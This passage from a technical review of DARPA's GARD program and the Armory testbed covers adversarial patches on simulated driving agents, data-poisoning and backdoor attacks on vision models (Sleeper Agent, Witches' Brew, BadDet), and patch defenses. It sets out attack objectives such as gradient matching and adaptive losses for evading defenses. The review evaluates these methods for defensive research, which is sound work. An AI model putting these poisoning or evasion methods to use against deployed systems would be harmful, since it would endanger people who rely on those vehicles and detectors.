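the sum of the squared distances to the waypoints. The smaller this sum is, the closer the planned path stays to where the car already is, so the car slows down. Rails predicts the brake setting directly, and the attacker simply maximizes it.

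The stopping attack worked on all three agents. For TCP, the team got the same result in three trials. The car did not stop when the patch was random noise or had been optimized without allowing for changes in color and lighting, so the patch's particular pattern caused the stop.

The steering attack changed the models' predictions but did not make the cars turn. On a straight road, the patch made TCP's model predict a path to the left, toward the oncoming lane, but the agent did not send a left-turn command. TCP and NEAT compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route and steer toward the GPS point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off these rules in TCP, the same attack caused a lane violation.

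NEAT stayed on course even without its GPS rules, probably because of its PID controller, standard control software that turns waypoints into steering and throttle commands. The team also replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant left turn, as if an attacker had complete control over it. With the rules on, both cars still stayed in their lanes. For TCP, the GPS rules alone make a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

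A test of the vision model alone would therefore have overstated the danger of the steering attack, but not of the stopping attack. This is because the agent can check its direction against a known route, but must be free to brake for obstacles that no route shows. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes another attack that exploits this freedom, using patches on pedestrians' T-shirts designed to make a driving system detect stop signs.

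Wong and colleagues tested only three agents at two locations in one town. The agents used only color cameras for vision. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches, so the team turned off lighting effects on them, which made the attacks easier than those in Xu and colleagues' rendered scenes. But the attacker did not know the agents' rules. An attacker who knew them could try to push the car off course by slightly less than the amount that triggers the GPS correction.

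## Poisoned training data in Armory

A poisoning attacker alters the data used to train a model, whereas the attacks described so far alter the inputs to a finished one. *Poisoning*, Armory's guide to poisoning tests, covers four attacks on classifiers and BadDet, a group of attacks on object detectors. In most of them, the attacker picks a source class, such as stop signs, and a target class, such as speed limit signs, and wants the model to give source-class images the target label.

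| Attack | Changes to the training data | What causes the error later |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | Visible trigger on source-class images, with false labels | The trigger |
| Clean-label backdoor | Visible trigger and faint changes on target-class images, with true labels | The trigger |
| Witches' Brew | Faint changes to target-class images, with true labels | One image chosen in advance |
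| Sleeper Agent | Faint changes to target-class images, with true labels | A trigger that never appears in training |
| BadDet | Visible trigger, with false labels or boxes | The trigger |

### Backdoors with a visible trigger

In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker might paste a small picture onto some of the stop sign images in a training set and relabel them as speed limit signs. The model learns to associate the picture with the false label. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, but must be able to change labels. The attack is easy to spot if anyone looks at the images, because a poisoned image has both a strange mark and the wrong label. For speech, Armory's triggers are short sounds, such as a whistle or clapping, mixed into the recordings.

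A clean-label backdoor doesn't change the training labels. Pasting the trigger onto correctly labeled speed limit signs would teach the model little about the trigger, because the signs are already easy to recognize. The attacker therefore adds a faint adversarial perturbation that makes each sign harder to recognize, so that the trigger becomes the easier clue. Armory's scenario overview describes placing the triggers on source-class images, but this must be a mistake. The source class here is stop signs, and correctly labeled stop signs with triggers would teach the model that the trigger means "stop sign".

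The clean-label attack is fragile. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reproduced it under roughly its original conditions, and it succeeded 86% of the time. The rate fell to 10% when they halved the permitted change to each image. It fell to 1% when they instead normalized the training data and randomly cropped and flipped the images, both common practices. However, they limited the size of the whole change, including the trigger. Armory's triggers are visible, so the attack may work better there.

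### Poisoned images without a trigger

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe. If the attacker could add a picture of that bag to the training set with the label "safe", training would teach the model this error directly. Instead, the attacker alters pictures of other bags that really are safe, so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as the mislabeled picture would.

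To do this, the attacker takes a clean model and minimizes

B = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

Here g₁ is the gradient of the loss for the bag's picture with the false label, with respect to the model's parameters, and g₂ is the sum of the corresponding gradients for the altered pictures with their true labels. B is 0 if g₁ and g₂ point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The formula ignores their lengths because gradients vary greatly in size during training.

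The attacker knows the design of the victim's network, but not its starting parameters or the order in which it will process the images. The victim may also crop and flip the images at random. When the attacker ignored this, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%. Including crops and flips in the optimization raised it to 91%.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time after altering 0.05% of the images, or roughly 600, and changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. Geiping and colleagues usually tested ten target images and trained one ImageNet model for each, so the 80% probably means eight successes out of ten. They also ran a harder test on Google's Cloud AutoML service, where they did not know the network's design, and allowed changes of up to 32 steps. The service gave the one target image the attacker's label in one of five training runs.

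Schwarzschild and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same rules. Each attack altered 1% of the images by at most 8 steps, and they averaged the results over three network designs. Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 3%.

The attacker also has to know exactly which image the system will receive, and a real bag would look different each time it passed a camera. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate of an older attack of this type fell from 92% to 7%. They did not repeat this test with Witches' Brew.

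*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by bringing back the trigger. It uses the same gradient matching, but computes g₁ from many source-class images with the trigger pasted on. The trained model then responds to the trigger on images the attacker has never seen, even though no training image contains the trigger. The attacker alters the images with the largest gradients and periodically retrains their own model on the poisoned data. With a randomly placed trigger, these two steps raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 85%.

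The table shows how success depended on the number of images altered. Each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps.

| Images altered | Share of training set | Source-class accuracy with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 61% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 40% | 50% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 23% | 72% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 16% | 81% |
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 85% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% throughout, so a routine check would not have revealed the backdoor. In these tests, the attacker and the victim used the same network design. When Souri and colleagues instead prepared the images on one design and trained two other designs on them, the average success rate was only about 30%. It rose to 54% when they prepared the images on a mixture of designs that still excluded the victim's.

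### The small-perturbation limit returns

The clean-label backdoor, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent all use the ℓ∞ norm to limit their faint changes to training images, usually to 8 or 16 out of 255 for each pixel value. The newer threat model, data poisoning, therefore still includes the norm-bounded one that GARD's founders had criticized.

The limit is easier to justify for poisoning. Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing case of an attacker bound by it, but a poisoner may have to get altered images past a person who checks the labels. If so, 16 steps may be too many, because Souri and colleagues cite earlier work in which human inspectors detected poisoned images effectively. With a limit of 8 steps, Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 85% to 37%. If nobody checks the images, the attacker doesn't have to limit the changes and could use the simpler dirty-label attack.

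GARD's rules barred defense teams from developing new attacks, but the papers that introduced Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent credit GARD funding, as does Schwarzschild and colleagues' comparison. All three also list other funders, so it isn't clear whether GARD's money paid for the attacks. The program at least supported some of the researchers whose attacks its evaluators then used.

### Attacks on object detectors

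*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who releases a poisoned dataset on the internet and has no access to the training process. The attacker adds a small chessboard pattern to some images and changes their labels or boxes to match the intended error. The table gives results for YOLOv3, the detector Armory uses in its version of the test, with "person" as the target class.

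| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Images poisoned | Success | Success after training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Creates a false person | 10% | 96% | 92% |
| Regional misclassification | Turns the marked object into a person | 30% | 59% | 18% |
| Global misclassification | Turns every object into a person | 30% | 49% | 15% |
| Object disappearance | Hides the marked person | 20% | 57% | 51% |

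The last column shows results for a user who downloads the poisoned detector and trains it further on their own clean dataset, which is common practice. This removed most of the misclassification backdoors but left the other two types largely intact. Chan and colleagues suggest that the misclassification backdoors weakened because the two datasets define some categories differently. For example, "tv" includes computer monitors in one but not the other.

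They also tested the trigger on clean detectors, a control missing from APRICOT. It caused those detectors to miss fewer than 5% of people, so it was not simply covering people up.

The success rates can still mislead, because a detector may report the same object under both a false label and its true one. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested the regional misclassification attack on three detectors and got success rates above 99%, but the detectors also found the object under its true label in 45% to 76% of cases. A car that detects both a person and a stop sign in the same place might well still stop.

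Dunnett and colleagues developed a stronger attack that lowered this figure to about 3% or less, but the attacker must control the training process as well as the data. Armory scores attacked images against both the true labels and the attacker's labels, which should expose some double detections, but its scenario guide lists the baseline results for poisoned detectors as "to be added".

### Scoring attacks and filters

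For backdoors in classifiers, Armory trains a model on the poisoned data and reports four main figures:

- Accuracy on all classes, with no triggers in the test images.
- Accuracy on the source class, with no triggers.
- Accuracy on all classes when the source-class images carry the trigger.
- Attack success rate, the share of source-class images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

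A successful attack scores high on all four. For Sleeper Agent with 500 altered images, the first, second and fourth figures were 92%, 92% and 85%. The third works out at about 84%, because the source class is only a tenth of CIFAR-10's test set. Armory also uses GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. If those classes were equally large, the same attack would lower overall accuracy by less than 2 points, so someone who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss it.

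Armory measures "fraction poisoned" as a share of the source class for dirty-label backdoors but as a share of the whole dataset for Witches' Brew, so the same setting is not directly comparable between the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, a setting of 0.1 would poison 500 images in a dirty-label test and 5,000 in a Witches' Brew test.

Many defenses against poisoning are filters, which try to remove the poisoned data before training. Armory compares them with two reference filters. The random filter removes data at random, to show how much a defense gains just by discarding data. The perfect filter removes all the data the attacker poisoned and nothing else. No real defense has a record of which data was poisoned, so Armory builds the perfect filter into the test itself.

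Results from Geiping and colleagues show why the random filter is useful. They poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, apparently all in one class of 5,000, and used a filter that removes outliers. When the filter removed 500 images, 248 of them were poisoned. Removing 500 images from the class at random would have caught about 200, because 40% of the class was poisoned. When the filter removed 1,000, it caught 467, compared with about 400 by chance, and left more than 1,500 poisoned images in the training set.

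Two of Armory's other baseline defenses, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for unusual patterns in a model's internal responses to the training data. Souri and colleagues tested both against Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72% |
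| Differentially private training | 13% | 70% |
| Blending training images (mixup) | 70% | 91% |

Differentially private training adds noise so that no single image has much influence on the model. Like activation clustering, it stopped most of the attacks but lowered accuracy by about 20 points, which few users would accept. Geiping and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Witches' Brew. Spectral signatures were the best compromise in the table, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time. Armory's remaining baseline, DP-InstaHide, combines blending with added noise.

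### Filters that discard unusual images

A filter that removes anomalies may also remove rare but legitimate images, such as snow-covered traffic signs, which leaves the model fewer examples of them to learn from. GARD's poisoning group developed two metrics for this problem. Both metrics divide each class into typical and unusual images, based on a separate model's internal responses to the images.

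Filter bias is the difference between the shares of the two groups that the filter removes:

filter bias = (removed from group 1 / size of group 1) − (removed from group 2 / size of group 2).

Suppose a class has 200 unusual images and 800 typical ones, and a filter removes 60 of the unusual images (30%) and 40 of the typical ones (5%). The filter has removed only 10% of the class, but 60% of the removed images are unusual, and the unusual images' share of the class falls from 20% to about 16%. The filter bias is the difference between the two removal rates, 0.30 − 0.05, or 0.25. A bias of 0 would mean that the filter removed the same proportion of each group.

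Model bias applies the same formula to correct classifications. If the model trained on the filtered data correctly labels 95% of typical images and 80% of unusual ones, the model bias is 0.15. A filter with a high filter bias can still do little harm if the model learns enough from the unusual images that remain, so reporting both measures is useful.

Armory's measure of filter bias counts every image removed, poisoned or not. A filter that correctly removes poisoned images will therefore appear biased if those images look unusual to the separate model. The groups also only roughly reflect what people usually mean by fairness, since an image may be unusual just because of its lighting.

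Armory also reports a p-value from a chi-squared test and treats higher values as a sign of less bias. This is misleading, because a p-value depends on the number of images as well as the size of the difference. In the example above, the p-value is practically zero. With a tenth as many images and the same removal rates, it would be about 0.0009, although the filter would be just as biased.

Armory uses a measure it calls perplexity to check whether a filter wrongly removes clean images from some classes more than others. Let p be each class's share of the clean images that the filter removed, and q its share of all clean images. The documentation defines perplexity as exp(KL), where KL = Σ p log(p/q), and gives its range as 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. But KL is never negative, so exp(KL) is never below 1. The stated range fits exp(−KL), so the formula is probably missing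 a minus sign. For example, if there are ten equally large classes and all the wrongly removed images come from one of them, exp(KL) is 10 and exp(−KL) is 0.1.

Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) tested several defenses for this kind of side effect in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*. They found that many improved robustness to poisoning but reduced fairness between subgroups of the data, and they recommended measuring bias in every evaluation of a defense. A defense shown only to lower the attack success rate may therefore have shifted some of the errors onto rare but legitimate inputs.

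### How an attacker could reach the training data

All of these attacks depend on access to the training data, which Armory grants the attacker. A real attacker could get it by posting altered images online and waiting for someone to collect them. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that Open Images, a public dataset, has about 9 million samples taken from the web, often from unknown sources, which is too many for anyone to check properly. They also cite a survey in which 28 organizations were more worried about poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning, though the survey doesn't show that such attacks have happened.

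Large datasets are hard to check, but they are also harder to poison because an attacker has to poison more images to reach the same percentage. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, while 1% of Open Images is 90,000. The same percentage also may not have the same effect on datasets of different sizes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success rates changed with no consistent trend.

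Someone who posts images also has little control over which ones end up in the dataset. Souri and colleagues tested a version of Sleeper Agent that poisons images from every class instead of only the target class. With 1% of the images altered, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 42%. Tripling the number of altered images raised it to 67%.

BadDet needs much more access, because it poisons 10% to 30% of the images and falsifies their labels. An outsider could hardly do this to an existing dataset, but someone who publishes a new one could. Dunnett and colleagues argue that an attacker could control training itself, since many organizations outsource it, run it on cloud services or start from models made by others. An attacker who controls training doesn't need to hide small changes in the data.

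Backdoor attackers also need to show the trigger to the finished system. Armory's poisoning tests add the trigger digitally, as Chan and colleagues did in their experiments. Chan's group expected their attacks to work in the physical world too, but Dunnett and colleagues cite later work in which traffic-sign detectors trained with digital triggers responded poorly to physical ones. An attack with a high success rate in Armory may therefore not work with a real sticker on a sign.

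### Checking a finished model

Armory's filters don't help someone who receives a model without its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, addressed this problem in its TrojAI program. TrojAI focused on detecting backdoors in finished models, whereas Armory's poisoning tests mostly measure whether a defender can train a safe model on suspect data.

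Tests outside TrojAI suggest this is difficult. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model, did not identify the backdoored class in any of Souri and colleagues' experiments, though it was designed for more conventional backdoors. Chan and colleagues tried another method on 15 clean and 15 backdoored detectors. It classified 17 of the 30 correctly, barely better than guessing.

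A defender can also leave the model unchanged and check each input as it arrives. Chan and colleagues' defense, Detector Cleanse, blends pieces of clean images into each detected object and measures the uncertainty in the detector's label. A trigger tends to make that uncertainty unusually low or high. In a test on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images, the defense's accuracy was about 91% for object generation attacks and 89% for object disappearance attacks.

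The paper lists miss rates of 6.3% and 9.0% for these two attacks. For each attack, the miss rate, false alarm rate and accuracy add up to 100%, so the rates are apparently shares of all 1,000 images, not just the poisoned ones. If so, Detector Cleanse missed about 13% of the poisoned images in the generation attack and 18% in the disappearance attack.

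## How defenses performed under these tests

Armory's results tables also include models with a baseline defense. GARD's main metric, DFOM, is the share of lost accuracy that a defense restores. A reader can calculate it for each defense in the tables by using mAP in place of accuracy.

### What the baseline defenses restored

The table covers simulated street and overhead scenes from Armory's CARLA tests, and satellite images with a 75-pixel patch from Armory's xView test. Each pair of figures gives mAP without and then with the defense. Robust DPatch was the weaker attack in every test.

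| Test | Attack | mAP, no attack | mAP, under attack | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, color | Robust DPatch | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 | −1.14 |
| Street, color and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street, color and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Overhead, color | Robust DPatch | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Overhead, color and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.29 |
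| Overhead, color and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Satellite | Robust DPatch | 0.284 / 0.232 | 0.184 / 0.146 | −0.38 |
| Satellite | Masked PGD | 0.284 / 0.232 | 0.071 / 0.094 | 0.11 |

On the street scenes, the defense recovered almost all the performance that the color-and-depth detector lost to Robust DPatch, but less than a fifth of what it lost to Adversarial Patch. Both tests used the same detector, defense and 20 images. A researcher who ran only Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, would have reported a score close to DARPA's final image target of 0.95.

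The high score is also imprecise. Robust DPatch lowered the undefended detector's mAP by only 0.09, so from rounding alone, the true DFOM could be anywhere from about 0.78 to 1. Scores also depend on the choice of images. On the 31 development images, the same defense scored 0.64 against Robust DPatch and 0.48 against Adversarial Patch.

Armory's table does not name the defense it used for the detector that takes color and depth images, but it is unlikely to be JPEG compression. Armory's version of JPEG compression is not fully differentiable, so the Adversarial Patch attack cannot compute gradients through it, and Armory has no result for that attack against the defended color detector. The attack did run against the defended color and depth detector.

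JPEG compression made the color detector worse in both CARLA tests, with or without an attack. The satellite defense, which was probably also JPEG compression, lowered mAP on unaltered images from 0.284 to 0.232. Even if Masked PGD had done no more damage, the DFOM would have been only 0.76. The defended satellite detector scored below the undefended one in four of the six combinations of three patch sizes and two attacks.

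A baseline defense that lowers performance also makes DIBD, GARD's other main metric, meaningless. DIBD divides a new defense's gain by the baseline's gain. Under a Masked PGD attack with a 50-pixel patch, the satellite baseline lowered mAP from 0.142 to 0.139. A new defense that raised it to 0.242 would restore 70% of the mAP lost to the attack, but its DIBD would be −33.

Armory included these simple defenses for comparison. Their results show how difficult the tests were, but GARD's teams were supposed to do much better.

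### Finding the patch and covering it

Many patch defenses find the patch, cover it and pass the picture to an unchanged detector. One of them is Segment and Complete (SAC), by Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland. DARPA had selected Johns Hopkins for GARD, and the team used Armory's satellite-image detector, so SAC probably came out of the program. It works in three steps:

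1. A small neural network, the segmenter, estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks the pixels above 0.5.
2. SAC compares the marked area with every possible square of a few set sizes. If a square matches closely enough, SAC covers all of it.
3. SAC turns the covered pixels black and runs the detector.

Liu and colleagues first trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with patches designed to fool the detector. They then trained it on patches optimized with PGD to fool the segmenter itself. Neither the segmenter nor the second stage of training depends on a particular detector.

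The second step comes with a guarantee. A square with sides of s pixels matches if

d / s² ≤ γ,

where d is the number of pixels on which the square and the marked area disagree, and γ is the tolerance. Suppose a patch of 100 by 100 pixels is in the picture, and the segmenter marks 7,500 of its 10,000 pixels plus 300 pixels outside it. Then d is 2,800 and the ratio is 0.28. With a tolerance of 0.3, SAC is certain to cover the whole patch.

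The guarantee no longer holds if the segmenter makes more mistakes than that, and an attacker can try to cause them. SAC also covers every other square that matches, so it may black out much of the surroundings. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports both problems in CARLA. A retrained SAC removed noisy patches but missed a camouflage pattern, and it covered so much of the scene that detection became harder.

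Against 100-pixel patches on ordinary photographs, SAC raised mAP from 14.4% to 45.0%, a DFOM of 0.88. Without an attack, mAP was 49.0%.

A segmenter learns what patches look like from examples, so it may miss a new kind. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, proposed a defense without any training on patches. PAD assumes that a patch has little to do with its surroundings and that its image quality differs from theirs. It checks for both:

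1. PAD slides a window across the picture and measures how much information each window shares with its neighbors.
2. It compresses the picture again at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. Areas that came from a different source tend to change by a different amount.
3. It averages the two resulting maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values, and removes stray dots.
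4. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general tool for outlining things in pictures, outlines every region. PAD blacks out each region that lies mostly within the suspicious area.

The published description of PAD's first check is inconsistent. A patch should share little information with its surroundings, but the formula gives the highest values to windows that share the most, and PAD keeps the highest values. Either the paper leaves out a step that reverses the scale, or the check works for a reason other than the stated one.

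On APRICOT's development photographs, PAD reduced the targeted success rate to 2.27%, almost the same as SAC's 2.17%. PAD was not trained on any patches, while Liu and colleagues had trained SAC on outlines of APRICOT's own patches.

The two defenses differed more in Jing and colleagues' digital tests on photographs of pedestrians. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, which had an mAP of 96.1% without an attack. The DFOM values are calculated from the published scores.

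| Patch | mAP, no defense | DFOM, SAC | DFOM, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 100 pixels wide | 3.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Printable pattern | 50.4% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Natural-looking pattern P1 | 60.7% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Natural-looking pattern P5 | 72.2% | 0.01 | 0.71 |

SAC's score ranges from perfect to almost zero on the same detector. It located fewer than 1% of the P5 patches because they look nothing like the noise it was trained on. DARPA had asked for defenses against whole classes of threats to avoid this kind of failure. PAD came closer to that aim, but it still failed against P1 in most cases.

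### Defenses with a guarantee

Certified defenses offer a proof for a more limited problem. They can guarantee for some images that no pattern on a patch up to a set size will change a particular result.

ObjectSeeker, for example, divides the picture along vertical and horizontal lines and runs the detector on the parts. If one part shows enough of a person and none of the patch, the attacker cannot affect what the detector finds there. DetectorGuard instead raises an alarm when the picture seems to contain an object that the detector has not reported. DetectorGuard does not remove the patch, so the system stops working normally during an attack.

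ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, and it assumes a limited number of patches. Jing and colleagues put a patch on almost every pedestrian, which broke that assumption. Faster R-CNN scored lower with ObjectSeeker than with no defense on all nine printable and natural-looking patches.

Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defenses under conditions closer to those the defenses assume. With one patch in the picture, a YOLOv3 detector's average precision for people was 32% without a defense, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with PAD. Adding a second patch reduced ObjectSeeker's precision only slightly, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of patches.

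This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a certified defense, a guarantee that also covers untried attacks. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many detections had a certificate, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the guarantee was worth the lower score.

### Adversarial training against patches

Adversarial training changes the detector rather than the image. Mądry and colleagues' version protects a model against small perturbations. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well that protection carries over to visible patterns, using a Faster R-CNN model trained against pixel changes of at most 8 on a 255-step scale.

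Under two attacks that made imperceptible changes to images, the model's average precision for people stayed above 93%, close to its 96% on unaltered images. It fell to 55% with a patch pasted onto each person like a piece of cardboard, and to 10% with a larger patch on a T-shirt. Clothing covered in an adversarial texture lowered it to 29%. The critics of small-perturbation tests had predicted this kind of failure.

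Training directly on patches is possible but slow. When Liu and colleagues tried it as a comparison for SAC, one pass through COCO's training images took about 32 hours on their server with ten graphics processors. They stopped after ten passes, which took roughly two weeks.

### How an adaptive attack gets around a defense

Most of the good results for SAC and PAD come from patches that the attacker optimized against the detector alone. An adaptive attacker also wants the defense to overlook the patch. One way to achieve this is to minimize

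L = L₁ + λL₂,

where L₁ is low when the detector makes the intended error, L₂ is low when the defense finds nothing suspicious, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. Against a defense that looks for strong textures, for instance, L₂ could measure the amount of texture in the patch.

SAC's 0.5 threshold also blocks gradients, much like the rounding in JPEG compression. An attacker can still run the real defense but compute gradients as if the blocked step passed its input through unchanged. The resulting gradient direction is approximate but often good enough. Liu and colleagues used this method against SAC and a version of it against JPEG compression. Armory's developers could have used it to fill the gap in their CARLA table.

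A defense can withstand an adaptive attack and still be weak, because the attack may be a poor one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, by studying how each defense worked and building a separate attack for its weakest part.

SAC's history is similar. Liu and colleagues reported that it held up well under adaptive attacks, but Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass. When Zhang and colleagues added SAC to their adversarially trained detector and attacked the two together, average precision under the cardboard-style patch was 55.46%, the same as without SAC, probably because the segmenter had marked nothing.

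### A comparison of eleven defenses

Before Zheng and colleagues' comparison in August 2025, researchers had tested patch defenses with different attacks, settings and patch positions. Zheng's team tested 11 defenses under the same conditions, using 13 attacks on 11 detectors. They made 94 kinds of patches and applied them to photographs of people and everyday scenes, producing 94,000 images.

The table shows average precision in detecting people under attacks meant to hide them, for four of the nine defenses in the main comparison. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. NutNet uses a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like to find areas that do not fit.

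| Defense | Mean over all tests | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | not given |
| SAC | 61% | 21% |
| PAD | 76% | 41% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% |

The three best defenses have nearly the same mean, but their worst results differ by up to 15 points. An attacker can choose the patch that works best, so the worst result is the better guide to security. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle, while SAC took less than a tenth of a second.

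Training SAC on a wider range of patches made it much more effective. On images containing a patch called AdvCloak, average precision was 4% with the original SAC and 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their dataset, which did not contain that patch. Part of SAC's weakness therefore came from its training data rather than its method of finding and covering patches.

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patches and photographed them in 540 frames with a phone, from 3 to 9 meters away and at five light levels. The defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Most defenses that had done well in the digital tests also did well in the physical one.

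PAD was the exception, and many of the other defenses overtook it. It could find and remove the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and black them out. PAD's last step may be responsible, because SAM outlines people as well as patches, and PAD removes any outlined region that looks suspicious enough. Jing and colleagues had reported good results on 1,100 photographs of their own printed patches, so PAD's performance evidently depends a lot on the scene.

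*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a similar problem in high-resolution driving images. PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes covered buildings behind pedestrians instead. In some tests, the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it. The paper attributes this to PAD having been trained on a different dataset, but PAD has no training step. Its fixed settings may instead suit the smaller images on which Jing and colleagues mostly tested it.

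Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which got past many of the defenses but left PAD largely unaffected, because SAM's complexity makes it hard to optimize a patch through SAM. PAD may only be masking its gradients, however, so this result is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. PAD also takes 30 seconds per image, so an attack with 1,000 steps would take more than eight hours for a single image. An attacker with more time and computing power might do better.

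### A defense built to face adaptive attacks

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which they designed with adaptive attackers in mind. ASD separates a picture into fine, medium and coarse detail, and blurs any area where the detail is unusually strong. An adversarially trained detector then processes the result. An attack pattern faint enough to escape blurring should be too weak to fool the detector.

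Their mathematical argument for this combination is incomplete. They prove that a small change to the pixels can cause only a small change in the measured detail. They then conclude the reverse, that a pattern with little detail must be a small change to the pixels. But painting a large area one flat color changes the pixels a lot and adds almost no detail except at the edges.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on ASD, including one that restricted the patch to a range of brightness too narrow for ASD to detect. This attack lowered average precision to 59% with an ordinary detector, but none of the three lowered it below 88% with the adversarially trained detector.

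The next table compares ASD with other defenses, each added to the same adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and tested against adaptive attacks. The figures are average precision for detecting people.

| Added defense | Cardboard-style patch | T-shirt patch | Textured clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| SAC | 55% | 9% | 26% | 41% |
| NAPGuard | 82% | 37% | 28% | 41% |
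| ASD | 88% | 62% | 70% | 55% |

NAPGuard helped against patches but not against patterns that covered the clothes, probably because it looks for a distinct object with edges. ASD did best in all four tests and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered pictures of people, but camouflage clothing still lowered its score by more than 40 points. On another detector, FCOS, camouflage lowered average precision to 32% even with ASD.

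This comparison did not include PAD. Zhang and colleagues also designed the attacks on their own defense, so the ASD figures are best read as upper bounds until other researchers try to break it.

### Printed patches on car roofs

Most of these tests used pictures of people. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) tested a defense for cameras that view cars from above. Several of its authors work at Georgia Tech, Intel's partner in GARD, but ARMOR is unrelated to the Armory testbed.

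One study covers a fixed camera above a side street, for which only 780 training images were available. Its defense adapts an existing detector in three stages. The first trains the detector on ordinary pictures of the street. The second blacks out everything except the cars and covers the middle of each car's roof with a patch of random colors, so the detector learns to recognize cars without relying on the background or that part of the roof. The third mixes ordinary pictures back in, because the detector would otherwise start falsely detecting cars in the background.

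Wang and colleagues then printed adversarial patches and attached them to car roofs. They measured the detector's average confidence for real cars. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50.

| Conditions | Undefended | Trained on ordinary street pictures | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
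| Motion blur, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR kept average confidence above the threshold in every case, but confidence varied enough from car to car that some cars probably fell below it. Half of the improvement against the printed patch came from ordinary training on pictures of the street. ARMOR also lowered confidence on blurred pictures without a patch, from 0.95 to 0.65.

The printed patches were a transfer attack, optimized for the undefended detector. Wang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only digitally. The first lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.62, and a variant that started from a random pattern lowered it to 0.48, just under the threshold. Nobody has yet shown how ARMOR performs against a printed patch designed to beat it.

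PAD did poorly in the digital tests. Average confidence with PAD was 0.48 under the transfer attack and 0.30 or less when the attacker optimized the patch for the detector PAD was protecting, without taking PAD into account. Wang and colleagues suggest that PAD had trouble telling the smooth patches from normal parts of the image, and that nearby construction sites interfered with detection.

### What DARPA said the program achieved

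DARPA's public account of GARD is favorable but contains almost no numbers. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, said GARD had produced "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise added to sensor data. DefenseScoop reported that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes military use of AI and could adapt the tools to its needs.

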